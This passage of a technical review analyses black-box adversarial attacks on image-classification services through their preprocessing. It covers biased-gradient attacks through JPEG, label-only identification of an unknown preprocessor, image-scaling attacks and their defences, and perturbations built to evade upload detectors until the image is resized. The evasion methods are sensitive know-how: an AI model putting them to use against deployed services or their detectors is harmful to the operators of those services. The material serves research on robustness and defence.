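The bypassing attack works if processing an image a second time changes nothing and if the preprocessor's output can take any value. Rounding breaks the second condition, so the attack does not suit JPEG or a reduction in the number of colour levels. For these, Sitawarin and colleagues propose the *biased-gradient attack*, which modifies the gradient estimate in four steps:

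1. Add random noise to the current image and run the attacker's own copy of the preprocessor on the result.
2. Upload the processed version and record the label.
3. Average the labels as before, but multiply each by the change that remained after preprocessing instead of by the original noise. This gives a gradient in model space.
4. Pass that gradient back through the preprocessor with the chain rule, using Shin and Song's differentiable version for JPEG.

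The estimate is biased because it favours patterns that survive preprocessing, and those are the ones the attacker needs. At the end, the attacker looks for an image $z$ that minimises

$$\|z-x\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|t(z)-x_m^{\text{adv}}\|_2^2,$$

where $x_m^{\text{adv}}$ is the adversarial image in model space. A search over $\lambda$ finds the smallest value that still produces a wrong label, at a cost of one query per value tried.

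The table gives mean L2 distances for the untargeted attack, with the biased-gradient version as the aware one.

| Preprocessor | Naive | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Crop, 256 to 224 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour resizing, 1024 to 224 | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Reduction to 4 bits per colour | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| Hyperprior, a neural codec | 25.1 | 15.8 |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that knowing the preprocessor matters more than having the best attack algorithm, and that even their weakest preprocessor-aware attack beats every naive one. That holds for resizing from 1024 pixels but not for cropping, where the aware version of the Sign-OPT attack needed a perturbation of size 5.8 and naive HopSkipJump needed only 4.2. The algorithm still matters more when the preprocessor discards less than a quarter of the pixels.

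The neural codec is also an exception to their claim that aware attacks do as well against the pipeline as against the bare model. A second pass through such a codec changes the image again, so the classifier does not receive exactly what the attacker uploaded. Those tests used a slightly larger input, so the comparison with 3.6 is inexact, but the difference in input size is too small to explain a factor of four.

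### Does JPEG make the system easier to attack?

The 1.5 for JPEG is less than half the bare model's 3.6, which suggests that compression weakened the system. The paper's other results are less clear. All figures below are mean distances, and those with JPEG come from the aware attack.

| Preprocessor | Untargeted HopSkipJump | Targeted HopSkipJump | Targeted QEBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 32.2 | 19.1 |
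| JPEG, quality 100 | 2.8 | 32.5 | 19.2 |
| JPEG, quality 80 | 2.3 | 29.2 | 21.9 |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 1.5 | 25.1 | 21.0 |

With HopSkipJump, the distance mostly falls as compression gets stronger. With QEBA, a related attack, JPEG at quality 80 or 60 makes the system slightly harder to attack. (Another table in the paper has 26.1 instead of 21.0 for quality 60, which would strengthen that conclusion.)

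QEBA instead makes its noise by enlarging a small random image, so the noise contains only coarse patterns. This also helps against the bare model, where it reduced the targeted distance from 32.2 to 19.1. JPEG removes fine patterns too, so the JPEG-aware version of HopSkipJump gets coarser noise as a side effect. Much of that version's advantage may therefore come from a better search, which an attacker could use just as well without JPEG. Running the same JPEG-filtered noise against the bare model would test this.

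JPEG could still help the attacker in the untargeted case, since rounding can enlarge a small change and compression itself causes some errors. But in Shin and Song's white-box figures, an attacker who acts before the codec got no such benefit. The distances also depend heavily on tuning. With HopSkipJump's default step size, the aware untargeted attack at quality 60 needed a distance of 22.2 instead of 1.5. And because the distances are only upper bounds on the smallest change that would work, they can't prove which system is weaker.

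### Finding an unknown preprocessor

Both aware attacks require the attacker to know the preprocessor. Sitawarin and colleagues recover it by guessing and checking, again using only labels.

The attacker first builds an *unstable pair*, two images that differ by one brightness level in a single colour value but receive different labels. The attacker starts with any two images that have different labels and mixes them, taking about half the pixels from each. The mixture replaces whichever image has the same label as it, which halves the number of differing pixels. Repeating this, and then halving the remaining difference in value, takes about 40 queries. The two final images are so close to the boundary that almost any disturbance could change one of their labels.

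Next the attacker guesses a preprocessor, such as bilinear resizing to 256 pixels. On their own computer, they make many small changes to both images, keeping only those that the guessed preprocessor would erase. Then they upload the altered pair. If the guess is right, the classifier receives the same inputs as before, so neither label can change. If the guess is wrong, some of the changes reach the classifier and will probably flip a label. If a wrong guess survives each trial half the time, it has less than a 1% chance of surviving seven independent trials.

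They tested the method on machine-learning models hosted on the website Hugging Face, because most of those models come with a description of their real preprocessing. Each row covers ten ImageNet classifiers.

| What the attacker has to find | Mean number of queries |
|---|---|
| Any resizing to between 200 and 800 pixels | 632 |
| One of the typical resizing methods | 49 |
| Any centre crop | 52 |
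| JPEG quality between 50 and 100 | 70 |

An attacker can find the crop size quickly by binary search, because a guess that is too large always passes the check. With such a guess, the attacker changes only the outer border of the image, which the real crop also removes. Passing therefore shows that the real preprocessor erases whatever the guessed one erases, but doesn't prove that the two are identical.

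The attacker can recover several preprocessors one after another by treating the later ones as part of the classifier. The method finds only operations that the attacker has listed as candidates. It would also need changes for a service that transforms images at random, because a label could then flip even after a correct guess. For ordinary services, though, recovery takes few queries and happens only once, while the attack that follows uses 5,000 queries on each image.

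### A benchmark that restored the preprocessing

Some attackers make no queries and rely on adversarial examples made on a substitute model. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, found that earlier tests often fed such images straight into the target model, without the cropping and resizing used in deployment. Those tests make the deployed system look less robust than it is, whereas a naive attack on a resizing service makes the service look more robust than it is.

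Li and colleagues made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 with iterative FGSM and a budget of 8/255. Restoring each target's usual preprocessing raised the targets' mean accuracy on these examples from 86.16% to 87.79%, so testing the models without it had made the systems look more vulnerable than they were. The difference is only 1.63 percentage points, but the attack was weak even without preprocessing. The targets had classified all the clean images correctly, so the attack's mean error rate was 13.84%, and preprocessing prevented about one in eight of those errors.

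Li and colleagues assume that a transfer attacker can't know the preprocessing, which is reasonable if the attacker never contacts the service. But an attacker who can send even a few hundred queries could identify the preprocessor with the guess-and-check method and then optimise through it, so 87.79% may be too high for that attacker.

### Hiding one picture inside another

A resizer that reads only a few pixels also allows an attack that doesn't depend on the classifier's weaknesses. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) introduced *image-scaling attacks*, in which one picture turns into another when the system shrinks it. The paper reports successful attacks on image services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent.

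Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the attack as an optimisation problem. Given a source photograph $S$ and a target picture $T$, the attacker looks for

$$\min_\Delta\;\|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta)-T\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

For example, a large photograph of a cat becomes a picture of a dog when it is shrunk to the classifier's input size. Apart from the small tolerance $\epsilon$, this is the pseudo-inverse problem again, with $v$ as the whole difference between the dog and the shrunken cat. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the attacker changes only the few pixels that the resizer samples, so at least 95% of a 1024-pixel photograph stays the same. If the resizer averaged blocks instead, the attacker would have to add the full difference everywhere, and anyone looking at the photograph would see the dog.

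Quiring and colleagues identify this uneven use of pixels as the root cause. Many common resizing methods compute each output pixel from a small window around a sampling point. When the points are further apart than the window is wide, the pixels between windows have no influence on the result. Bilinear resizing was the default in all three deep-learning frameworks they examined, though implementations differ in how many pixels they use. Even a perfectly robust classifier would mislabel the original image, because it would correctly label the resized image it receives.

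Their defence replaces the pixels that the resizer will read with values computed from neighbouring pixels, such as the median. They report that it stops every variant of the attack, including those that take the defence into account. A later paper from the same group, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), adds methods that reliably detect when the whole picture has been swapped.

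### Combining the resizer and the classifier

Stopping one picture from turning into another does not stop an attacker from using the same pixels for a small adversarial perturbation. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined the two in a decision-based attack. They draw random noise $u$ in model space and map it back to the large image with the gradient of

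$$\|t(X+U)-(t(X)+u)\|_2^2$$

with respect to $U$. At $U = 0$ this gradient is $-2J_t^\top u$. The minus sign makes no difference to symmetric noise, so for nearest-neighbour resizing the method simply places the noise on the pixels that the resizer reads.

Gao and colleagues tested five defences against image-scaling attacks and got around four of them. One defence, a median filter, can stall the search. If three pixels have values 1, 2 and 3, raising the middle one lifts the median from 2 to 3, but raising it further has no effect. They therefore replaced the median with a weighted average when computing the gradient, which spreads the change over several pixels. For a filter that picks pixels at random, they averaged over the random choices on their own computer, so EOT needed no extra queries to the service.

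They describe the resizer as amplifying black-box attacks. Whether it does depends on how one measures the change. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests, this method needed an L2 distance of 3.9 on images of 1024 by 1024 pixels, slightly more than the 3.6 for the bare model. But the 3.9 is measured over a much larger photograph in which most pixels stay the same, so the change may well be harder to see.

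### Perturbations that wait for preprocessing

In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed perturbations that have little effect until a system resizes or compresses the image. They target services that check each upload for adversarial patterns before processing it. Their method combines a coarse pattern that causes the wrong label with a fine pattern that hides this effect. Resizing and JPEG compression remove much of the fine pattern but leave the coarse one, so the image becomes adversarial before it reaches the classifier.

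A neural network trained on many image sizes and JPEG qualities generates the coarse pattern. The attack then takes 100 steps to find a fine pattern that brings the image's internal representation in a substitute model close to that of the original. The total perturbation budget is 16/255.

Before preprocessing, the substitute model labeled more than 97% of the images correctly. Other models averaged about 63%, or 84% if they had adversarial training. The images passed a separate detector 89.2% of the time, about four times as often as ordinary adversarial examples. After preprocessing, the attack succeeded up to 96.3% of the time against eight models that the paper calls robust, although only four of them had adversarial training.

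Hiding the attack barely reduces its success rate. Without the fine pattern, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time after preprocessing, but only 7.2% of the images kept their correct label before preprocessing. Ten steps of hiding raised the share of correctly labeled images to 37.2% and lowered the attack's success rate only to 91.6%.

Testing these files on the bare model would make the deployed system look far safer than it is. Li and colleagues found the reverse for ordinary transfer attacks. If the service doesn't resize or compress images, the perturbation usually stays inactive. The method also relies on the service checking the original upload. A detector placed after the resizer and compressor would receive the active version, in which the perturbation is much less well hidden.
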